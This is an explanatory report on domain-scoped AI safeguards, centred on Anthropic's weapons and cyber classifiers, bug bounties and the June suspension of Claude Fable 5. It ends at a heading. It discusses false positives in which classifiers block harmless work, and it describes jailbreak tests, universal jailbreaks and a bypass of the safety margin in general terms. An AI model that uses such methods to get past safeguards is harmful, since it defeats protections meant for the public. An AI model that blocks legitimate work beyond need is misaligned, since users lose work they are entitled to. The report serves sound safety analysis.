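# Domain-scoped safeguards and general robustness in frontier AI models

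## What a domain-scoped safeguard is and what it would mean for one to generalize

A domain-scoped safeguard protects against misuse of an AI model but acts only on content in named subject areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can help with tasks on almost any subject, including harmful ones such as culturing a pathogen, writing malware, running a romance scam or stalking a former partner. Each subject area in which people can misuse a model is a harm domain. Developers keep a domain list, a short set of harm domains that get special testing and the strongest protection, and cover the others with more general measures. Leading developers now run dedicated blocking systems for biology and cybersecurity, for instance. People disagree about whether that work also makes a model harder to misuse in other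 domains.

Domain lists look similar across the industry. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, covers three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research on their own. It focuses on these because failures there could cause severe, large-scale harm.

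Arguments about what belongs on the list also involve two other terms, uplift and dual use. Uplift is help towards causing harm beyond what a person could get without the model. A chemical formula found in standard reference books gives no uplift, but help troubleshooting a failed laboratory step might give a great deal. Something is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to repair software and attackers do to break into it. Both can make identical requests, so no safeguard can separate good requests from bad ones by topic alone.

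### The layers around a deployed model

According to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, developers usually practise defence-in-depth, layering several imperfect measures so that one may stop what another misses. Some of these layers work only in chosen domains.

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes selected material from the training text so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Filtering is domain-scoped almost by definition, because someone has to decide what to remove. A related method, unlearning, changes an already trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. Dual use complicates both methods. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the texts on pathogens that could help someone make a weapon also help vaccine researchers, and that a model may develop a dangerous ability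 by combining harmless material that no filter would catch.

Refusal training is much broader. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, using example refusals, human ratings of answers, or feedback that another AI system generates from written principles. The examples can involve any kind of harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, for example, discusses requests for help with fraud and with planning violent attacks alongside the company's work on cyber misuse. Developers also add extra refusal training in listed domains, so refusal training is a general safeguard with some domain-scoped additions.

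A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks exchanges between a user and a model and blocks or flags harmful content. Some classifiers work on the text, while others, known as probes, work on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. General moderation classifiers cover many types of harm, but the classifiers that developers build to withstand determined attack have mostly been domain-scoped, meaning limited to particular subjects. A developer may train one from a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. Those rules determine the classifier's scope, or what it is meant to block. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, notes that a component designed against one category of request can leave "other categories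 much more accessible".

Unlike the other layers, which act on content, account enforcement restricts, suspends or bans users whose behaviour looks dangerous. A ban is fully general in its effect, since the user loses the model for every purpose, but the trigger is often narrower. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts receive closer review when they pass set risk thresholds in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI concedes in the card that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" where the same work can be defensive or offensive.

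That bluntness is one reason for trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. These programmes make exceptions to domain-scoped blocks, so they closely follow the same list of domains. When Anthropic planned one for biologists, it proposed lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeping the cyber ones.

A person seeking help with a nerve agent may therefore face all of these layers, while someone using the same model to write scam letters may face only refusal training and whatever general moderation and enforcement the developer operates.

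### The case for a short list

Those who favour a short list argue that it makes sense to concentrate scarce engineering and testing effort on the very few kinds of misuse that could kill thousands of people, where the model might supply the missing expertise. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it said they were "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons and did not aim at unrelated problems. A narrow target also lets engineers write precise rules and hire specialists to try to break them. The UK AI Security Institute observes that a category with few benign uses is easier to block without getting in the way of legitimate work.

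The other half of the case is the cost of blocking, and here some arithmetic helps. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful, all in one domain. A classifier for that domain blocks all 10, so it has perfect recall, which is the share of truly harmful content that a safeguard catches. But it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and each of these mistakes is a false positive. That comes to about 10,000 false positives a day, or about 1,000 for every harmful exchange blocked.

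The cause is the rarity of the harm. Writing π for the share of exchanges that are harmful, Bayes' rule gives

odds that a block is correct = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (π ÷ (1 − π)).

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works through the same problem for tools that forecast violent re-arrest. If 1% of cases are truly positive, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for half its flags to be right. In the invented example, one exchange in a million is harmful, so the required ratio is about a million, while the classifier above has a ratio of a thousand.

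If nine more domains each get their own classifier with the same 0.1% error rate, and the errors are independent, a harmless exchange gets past all ten with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.004%. Together, the ten wrongly block the remaining 0.996%, nearly 100,000 exchanges a day. How bad that looks depends on how much harm the new domains contain.

| Invented case, with perfect recall | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Harmful exchanges blocked per day | False blocks per true block |
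|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 10 harmful exchanges in its domain | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten classifiers, no serious harm in the nine added domains | 99,550 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Ten classifiers, 10 harmful exchanges in each domain | 99,550 | 100 | about 1,000 |

Defenders of a short list think the world resembles the middle row, though their position allows for some harm in the added domains. If nine of the ten harmful exchanges fell in the first domain, the nine extra classifiers would block almost 90,000 more harmless exchanges a day to stop the one remaining harmful exchange. But if serious harm is spread evenly, as in the bottom row, a tenth classifier stops as much harm for each harmless exchange it blocks as the first does.

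Unlike those in the example, real classifiers do not err independently. A chemistry classifier and a biology classifier will tend to wrongly flag the same laboratory question, and this overlap pulls the total number of false blocks below 99,550. False positives also fall unevenly on users. A biology classifier will seldom flag a request for a birthday poem. If biology made up 1% of traffic and all 10,000 of that classifier's false blocks landed there, about one legitimate biology question in ten would be blocked. A second, slower check on flagged exchanges could sharply reduce the number of false blocks. If it wrongly upheld one false flag in a hundred, 10,000 false blocks would fall to 100, though it might also release something harmful.

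Recall is also adjustable. A developer can make a classifier block more readily, so that it catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests it knowingly blocks for this reason. How wide a margin to accept depends on how much harm a miss would do. Anthropic defended a high number of false positives in biology by arguing that misuse there could be catastrophic. A thousand false blocks may be acceptable to stop help with a pandemic virus, but few people would accept that many to stop one phishing email. That intuition keeps the list short, more than any count of exchanges does.

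### The case against it

The opposing view is that attackers go where protection is weak. An article in TIME argues that the field is "overly focused" on the scenario of a lone terrorist with a virus and pays much less attention to states, organised groups and other weapons. It also argues that protection against pandemics is not an adequate proxy for protection against these other threats. Because this criticism concerns gaps among weapons of mass destruction, it applies even if only mass-casualty harms deserve special treatment.

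The wider version also covers fraud, harassment and other everyday crime. Each case does less damage, but there may be far more of them, and a list of domains chosen for their worst cases will tend to leave them out. New abilities can also make a minor misuse serious before the list is updated.

"Attackers go where protection is thin" combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people whom safeguards stop in one domain will try another. This is plausible between similar means to the same end, such as biological and chemical weapons, but much less plausible between unrelated crimes, such as bioterrorism and invoice fraud. The second is that thin protection in a domain helps people who were already interested in it, such as fraudsters, whatever happens elsewhere. Criminologists have long studied the first effect, which they call displacement, and have found that it is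 far from inevitable. Sometimes crime also falls in places that a measure did not target, which they call a diffusion of benefits. So whether AI safeguards cause displacement has to be judged case by case, and the second, weaker claim seems only loosely connected to arguments about terrorism.

 Put more plainly, fraud can flourish in an unprotected domain whether or not anyone has moved there from a protected one.

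### Three distances a safeguard might travel

Much of this dispute would go away if protection built for one domain also worked in others. A developer could then cover many domains without building ten classifiers. Whether a safeguard "generalizes" in this sense depends on how far beyond its original domain it has to work.

Within-domain generalization is the narrowest kind. A biology safeguard has it if it stops harmful biology requests even when its builders never saw the request or the way it is disguised. The usual threat is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker would need help with many of them.

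The term "universal" can mislead, though. When Anthropic set out to limit universal jailbreaks in 2025, it meant attacks that would consistently extract long chains of CBRN information. An attack can be universal in that sense and still not work for anything else. Likewise, if a red team (a group that attacks a safeguard with permission, to test it) finds no universal jailbreak for biology, that is evidence only about biology.

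Adjacent-domain generalization means protection in a harm domain that shares knowledge or methods with the safeguard's listed domain, as chemistry does with biology. The two fields share vocabulary, equipment and suppliers, and training data for a classifier in one will include fragments of the other, so there is some reason to expect this generalization. But the same overlap could cause false positives in the adjacent domain without adding much protection.

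Generalization between unrelated domains, such as from biology to fraud, needs a different explanation because the subject matter no longer overlaps. Refusal training might teach a model something about harmful intent in general. A classifier might learn to recognize jailbreak attempts regardless of what they request. Banning a user certainly carries over to other domains. But there is no clear reason why a classifier that has learned only to recognize dangerous biology would also protect against fraud.

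### A gap is different from a weakening

When a model resists misuse in one domain but not in another, the simpler explanation is usually that the safeguard does not cover the second domain, rather than that protecting the first weakened the second. For instance, Anthropic places fraud and scams that involve no malware outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, and leaves some out-of-scope activities to separate classifiers. A scam letter that passes the cyber classifier is therefore not evidence that the classifier malfunctioned.

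Let p be the chance that an attempt at misuse in an unlisted domain succeeds. The cases differ in how p changes when the developer adds a safeguard for a listed domain, with everything else unchanged. If p falls, the safeguard has generalized. If p does not change, the safeguard does not extend to the unlisted domain. Covering one domain has weakened another only if p rises. This could happen if engineers neglected the unlisted domain, or if they retrained an overcautious model and loosened its refusals more widely than they intended. Testing one finished model in two domains cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not measure p before the safeguard was added.

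Displacement changes the number of attempts at misuse, n, and can do so without changing the probability that each attempt succeeds, p. The expected number of successful misuses is n × p. If AI-assisted fraud rose after a developer hardened its model against biological misuse, the cause could therefore be more attempts at fraud, weaker resistance to those attempts, or something unrelated to the safeguard. A count of incidents alone would not distinguish these explanations.

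## Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. It has published the full rules behind one version, so anyone can check what that classifier learned to block and what it learned to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Every attack test in the two papers used questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and neither paper tested a harm outside the classifiers' rules.

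### From written rules to a classifier

Engineers first write the constitution as two lists in ordinary English, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. In the chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published, the harmful list covers obtaining, making, formulating and delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and household cleaners.

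A language model with no refusal training then writes questions in every category, harmful and harmless, and answers them. A second model filters out any refusals. The engineers also translate the examples into other languages, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier is less likely to depend on any one wording.

Adding synthetic examples from the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included a general pool of harmless conversations. The likely reason is the trade-off between recall and false positives. If a classifier mistakes a chemistry lesson for a nerve gas recipe, developers have to set a more lenient blocking threshold, and more real attacks get through.

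In the 2025 design, one classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier updates its estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the score crosses the threshold. Some harmful text could appear before the cutoff, but Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in only 1.17% of the 10,000 attacks they examined.

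Anthropic built separate classifiers instead of giving the model more refusal training, partly because of results from early experiments. Training the model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, even when the harm was the same.

### The 2025 tests

The first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten CBRN questions. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a low estimate of 3,200. An automated grader compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards, and counted an answer as a success if it had at least half as much detail.

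None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The prototype was nearly unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

The second test was automated and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers trained new, smaller classifiers and attacked them with about 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, including disguises that had not appeared in the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with ordinary refusal training alone, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. This is good evidence that the classifiers generalize to new disguises within a domain. The 86% figure is also relevant to domains the classifiers don't cover, where refusal training may be most of the protection.

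The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They had a larger effect on chemistry, blocking an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test.

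Anthropic then opened a version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, again with chemical weapons as the only subject. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, after an average of 50 hours each, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Participants had some help that a real attacker would lack, since a grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

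An earlier Anthropic announcement of the bounty programme had named cybersecurity beside CBRN as a high-risk domain. The published results contain no cyber questions.

### Other harms, labelled harmless

The published rules provide the most direct evidence about generalization. The harmless list for the chemical-weapons classifier has a section called "harmful non-chemistry", with dozens of entries such as phishing, ransomware, identity theft and planning a school shooting. Anthropic generated training examples on these subjects and labelled them harmless, which trained the classifier to let them through. The label means only that other safeguards are meant to cover these subjects, and Claude's refusal training still applies to them.

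Sharma and colleagues deliberately included harmful non-chemistry examples in the training data. When they removed these examples and retrained, the classifiers got worse at their main task. Training a classifier to ignore other harmful topics, such as ransomware, apparently helps it recognize what counts as "chemical weapons".

They saw something similar when choosing which model to turn into a classifier. A model with no safety training worked better than one already trained to be harmless. They attribute this to safety training bringing in broader ideas of harm, so that a model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous when the rules require a finer distinction. If they are right, a broad sense of harm made the classifier worse, even though someone hoping for general robustness might want a classifier to draw on it.

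As a partial exception, the engineers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and its instructions are to flag these whatever the hidden content is. A chemical-weapons classifier might therefore block a fraudster's request if it was disguised in this way. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens. Measuring it would require comparing the success rate of attacks in an unlisted domain with and without the classifier, which neither paper does.

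Anthropic says its technique for building classifiers "can be adapted to any topic", and Sharma and colleagues used it with one constitution for CBRN weapons and another for chemical weapons alone. An existing classifier does not automatically cover a new domain, however. Engineers have to write new rules, generate new examples, retrain, choose a threshold and test again.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a separate nuclear weapons classifier, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. The news site FedScoop reported in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* that the work relied on a list of risk indicators from the NNSA and more than 300 synthetic test prompts, and that the agency checked the classifier's outputs.

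Retraining a classifier is probably easier than deciding what it should block. Anthropic says it can produce an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes when someone finds a new jailbreak. To decide what to block, developers can use an international treaty's list of substances for chemical weapons, but they have nothing comparable for fraud, where a scam letter may look just like a real one.

Broader classifiers also seem to produce more false positives. With the improved training method, the chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while Sharma and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 1.74% for the broader CBRN constitution. The thresholds may have differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but neither paper offers a closer estimate of how widening the scope affects false positives.

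### The May 2025 activation

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of protection in its safety policy. This was a precaution: the company had not ruled out that the model needed ASL-3, but had not established that the model did.

Anthropic announced a CBRN focus, but the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons while the company considered adding other CBRN threats, according to a footnote in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The classifiers' constitution had three parts instead of two: prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were closely related to the threat. Customers vetted by Anthropic could get exemptions.

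Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains the narrow protections with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that the most likely danger was a person with basic scientific training who needed dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak that kept working and did not make the answers much worse. The measures therefore did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also accepted weaker protection against threats that need only a little guidance and against routes to CBRN weapons that it had not studied. It thought both were less likely, but said it was uncertain.

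The same report contains another argument for keeping the list of blocked applications short. Because the classifiers block only a "relatively small number of applications", few people have a reason to attack them. Someone who wants malware gains nothing by breaking a biology classifier. If a wider classifier also blocked malware, many more people would look for ways around it, and some of their methods might work for biology too. Anthropic offers no data on this, but it is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of breadth, and it would affect the domain the company most wants to protect.

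The largest human test in the report was the public challenge, which concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic stressed that the challenge used different classifiers from the ones it deployed. The challenge is therefore better evidence for the method than for the deployed biology classifiers.

To test the new classifiers on biology, Anthropic disguised 25 expert-written questions in many ways, producing 10,000 attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a virology test. These lower rates are hard to interpret because both tests leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. Red-teamers also found several working jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes for them.

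In a small trial, Anthropic tested whether one such jailbreak was useful. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than the group with only internet search, but the group with the protected model and a working jailbreak did not, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

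### The January 2026 redesign

In the original pair of classifiers, the output classifier received only the answer, so it could miss answers that look harmless unless read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Red-teamers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new classifier required 50% more compute.

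To reduce the compute needed, the researchers arranged the classifiers in two stages. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe. In its simplest form the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of internal activations at the current token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing to run, because Claude has already computed the activations. During training the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd spike would not condemn a whole answer.

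The probe combined with a separate classifier caught more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers did, because the probe and classifier's mistakes overlapped less. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score gave slightly more weight to the probe than to the separate classifier.

None of these changes widened the classifiers' scope, which Anthropic did later with Claude Fable 5. If anything, the probe is more specialized than its predecessors, because its weights are fitted to one model's activations as well as to one set of rules.

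Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows.

| System | Added computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

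The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the system in the last row with the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the original design. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the remaining overhead is roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of production traffic in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the previous year's 0.38%, but that older figure came from a different classifier and a small sample. In the table, the original design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The two intermediate systems have lower rates than the final one.

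### What eight questions can measure

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, using eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one after 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight at that level of detail, so by the paper's criterion they found no universal jailbreak.

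A rate calculated from one event is imprecise. A standard 95% interval extends to 5.6 events, or 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the original design's rate. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts alone don't show that it is.

Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the paper. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's deployed classifiers on biology questions.

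Even a perfect score would cover only one domain and would not rule out partial jailbreaks. The programmer Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still be a worrying gap. Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak of its later model Claude Mythos, and that it described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

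Whether partial jailbreaks matter depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Going by their most successful red-teamer, they suppose that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

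0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 without safeguards. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, as the researchers point out, but the general effect is plausible. A leaky safeguard can still do a lot against a long project.

The classifier does far less against a task that needs only one good answer, as writing a scam letter might. With the same leak rate, it lowers the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. Even if Anthropic rewrote the rules for fraud and got an equally robust classifier, it would prevent only about a fifth of such attempts.

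## Claude Fable 5: a list widened at launch and narrowed two months later

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. Since 2025 Anthropic's biology classifiers had blocked only a small selection of questions related to weapons, but at the launch Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough".

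It gave two reasons. It was concerned about well-resourced groups using its models for very risky biological research, whereas its 2025 safeguards had assumed an attacker with basic scientific training. Models had also become better at real scientific work.

### The evidence for a wider biology block

Anthropic illustrated the second reason with a test on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), harmless viruses that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Altering an AAV's protein shell can improve a therapy, but some alterations stop the shell from assembling. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished shell sequences, each with a short insertion, and the models estimated how likely each was to assemble. They got no labelled examples of these sequences and could submit only once. The score was the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one,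 so guessing would score 0.5.

Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5 beat a simple application of ESM-2, an AI model built for proteins. Every other model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward did too, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so this result can't explain why Anthropic widened the block in June. The models differed more when the researchers gave them training data from another type of AAV. Older models' predictions got worse, while Mythos 5's held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Anthropic treats the test only as an early indicator, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

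A planning exercise gave stronger evidence. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. But six teams is a very small sample, and the specialists did slightly better in a similar exercise with the later Mythos 5.1.

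Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes between helping people with basic training make known weapons and replacing the rare experts who could develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of the first and judged that it was not capable of the second, though this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. The wider block was therefore a precaution against an ability Anthropic did not think the model had.

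### What the launch safeguards covered

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. In biology and chemistry they caught most requests, dangerous or not. Anthropic made them this broad so it could release the model sooner.

Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notified the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The fallback makes false positives less disruptive, since a student asking about cell division gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. It also limits the protection, because an attacker could still get any help that Opus 4.8 and its own safeguards allowed.

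A fourth classifier covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Anthropic feared speeding up rivals who might not have adequate safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on launch day, objected that some of the new measures changed the model without users' knowledge, and that they suggested Anthropic intended to protect its lead. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card to describe the AI development safeguard as a fallback to an Opus model, like the others. The added safeguards did not protect people at risk from fraud or harassment.

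At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, regardless of subject, to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. This included business customers' traffic.

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, comparing them comes close to measuring p, the chance that misuse succeeds, with and without the new safeguards. Anthropic gave both models harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without special instructions from Anthropic's apps, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time with its classifiers active, and Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time without them. The margins of error were about 0.2 percentage points, so the results give no sign that the classifiers made the model safer in general. The average could hide a gain in one area, and the test used single requests, not sustained attacks.

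Much of the preparation went into cybersecurity. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Such a shift could weaken protection elsewhere, but Anthropic did not say which teams lost people or what work they put aside.

The cyber safeguards did well in Anthropic's tests. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards. A public bug bounty on similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single hacking questions in only a few hours, and got several steps of some longer attacks after about two more days. It had not reliably completed a long attack by the time of release.

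### The safety margin and the four cyber tiers

Like Anthropic's other classifiers, the cyber classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

A simplified model shows how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. The requests that Anthropic most wants to stop start at a score of h, but the classifier blocks everything above a lower threshold, t. The safety margin is

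m = h − t.

If a jailbreak makes every request look less dangerous by an amount d, requests with true scores up to t + d get through. The attacker gets only material from the margin until d exceeds m, when seriously harmful requests start to get through too.

Real jailbreaks do not lower every score equally. One might make a single dangerous request look innocent enough to get past the margin. The margin also covers only requests that resemble hacking, so widening it blocks more debugging questions without stopping any more romance scams.

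After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published the four tiers of activity that its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish. The tiers depend largely on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
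| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
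| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

Defenders regularly do some of the work in the top tier, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection. Anthropic blocks it anyway because it is common in real attacks and could do great harm.

Several activities fall outside the tiers. Besides fraud without malware, Anthropic lists general financial and cryptocurrency crime, crypto wallet theft, web scraping, solving CAPTCHAs, and cheating in games. It does not say which of these its separate classifiers block and which it considers harmless.

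This boundary depends more on the method of a crime than on the victim's loss. The classifiers should block help with a phishing message that installs malware. A scam message that persuades someone to transfer their savings is out of scope because it involves no malware, even though the victim may lose more.

### A scope that moves with the market

Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities only when other widely available models cannot find them. Whenever a competitor releases a model that can find some of the blocked vulnerabilities, the rule therefore covers fewer of them, although Fable 5 itself has not changed.

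Anthropic reasons that blocking Fable 5 protects nobody if an attacker can get the same result elsewhere, and that it deprives defenders of a useful tool. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before anyone else would have greatly helped attackers, but the same ability would not help them today because every scanner detects it.

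But the rule makes one company's safeguards depend on another's. If every developer followed it, the least cautious developer would in effect decide what the others could release. The rule is also hard to apply to an undiscovered flaw, because nobody knows in advance which other models could find it.

### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

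The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

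Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work. The published tiers support that conclusion for the vulnerabilities but less so for the demonstration, because exploit development is in the high-risk tier whether or not other models can do it. The safeguard therefore failed to block an activity it was meant to block, even if the failure gave attackers no new ability.

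How serious the episode looks depends on which of those two facts matters more. Anthropic found that the jailbreak added very little to what people could already do. A government might reasonably worry that a bypass found within days of launch could lead to more dangerous ones, whatever it had produced so far.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

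The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The change therefore made Fable 5 somewhat worse for all the programmers who used it, in order to close a gap that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers only what they could already get from other models.

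### Grading jailbreaks by severity

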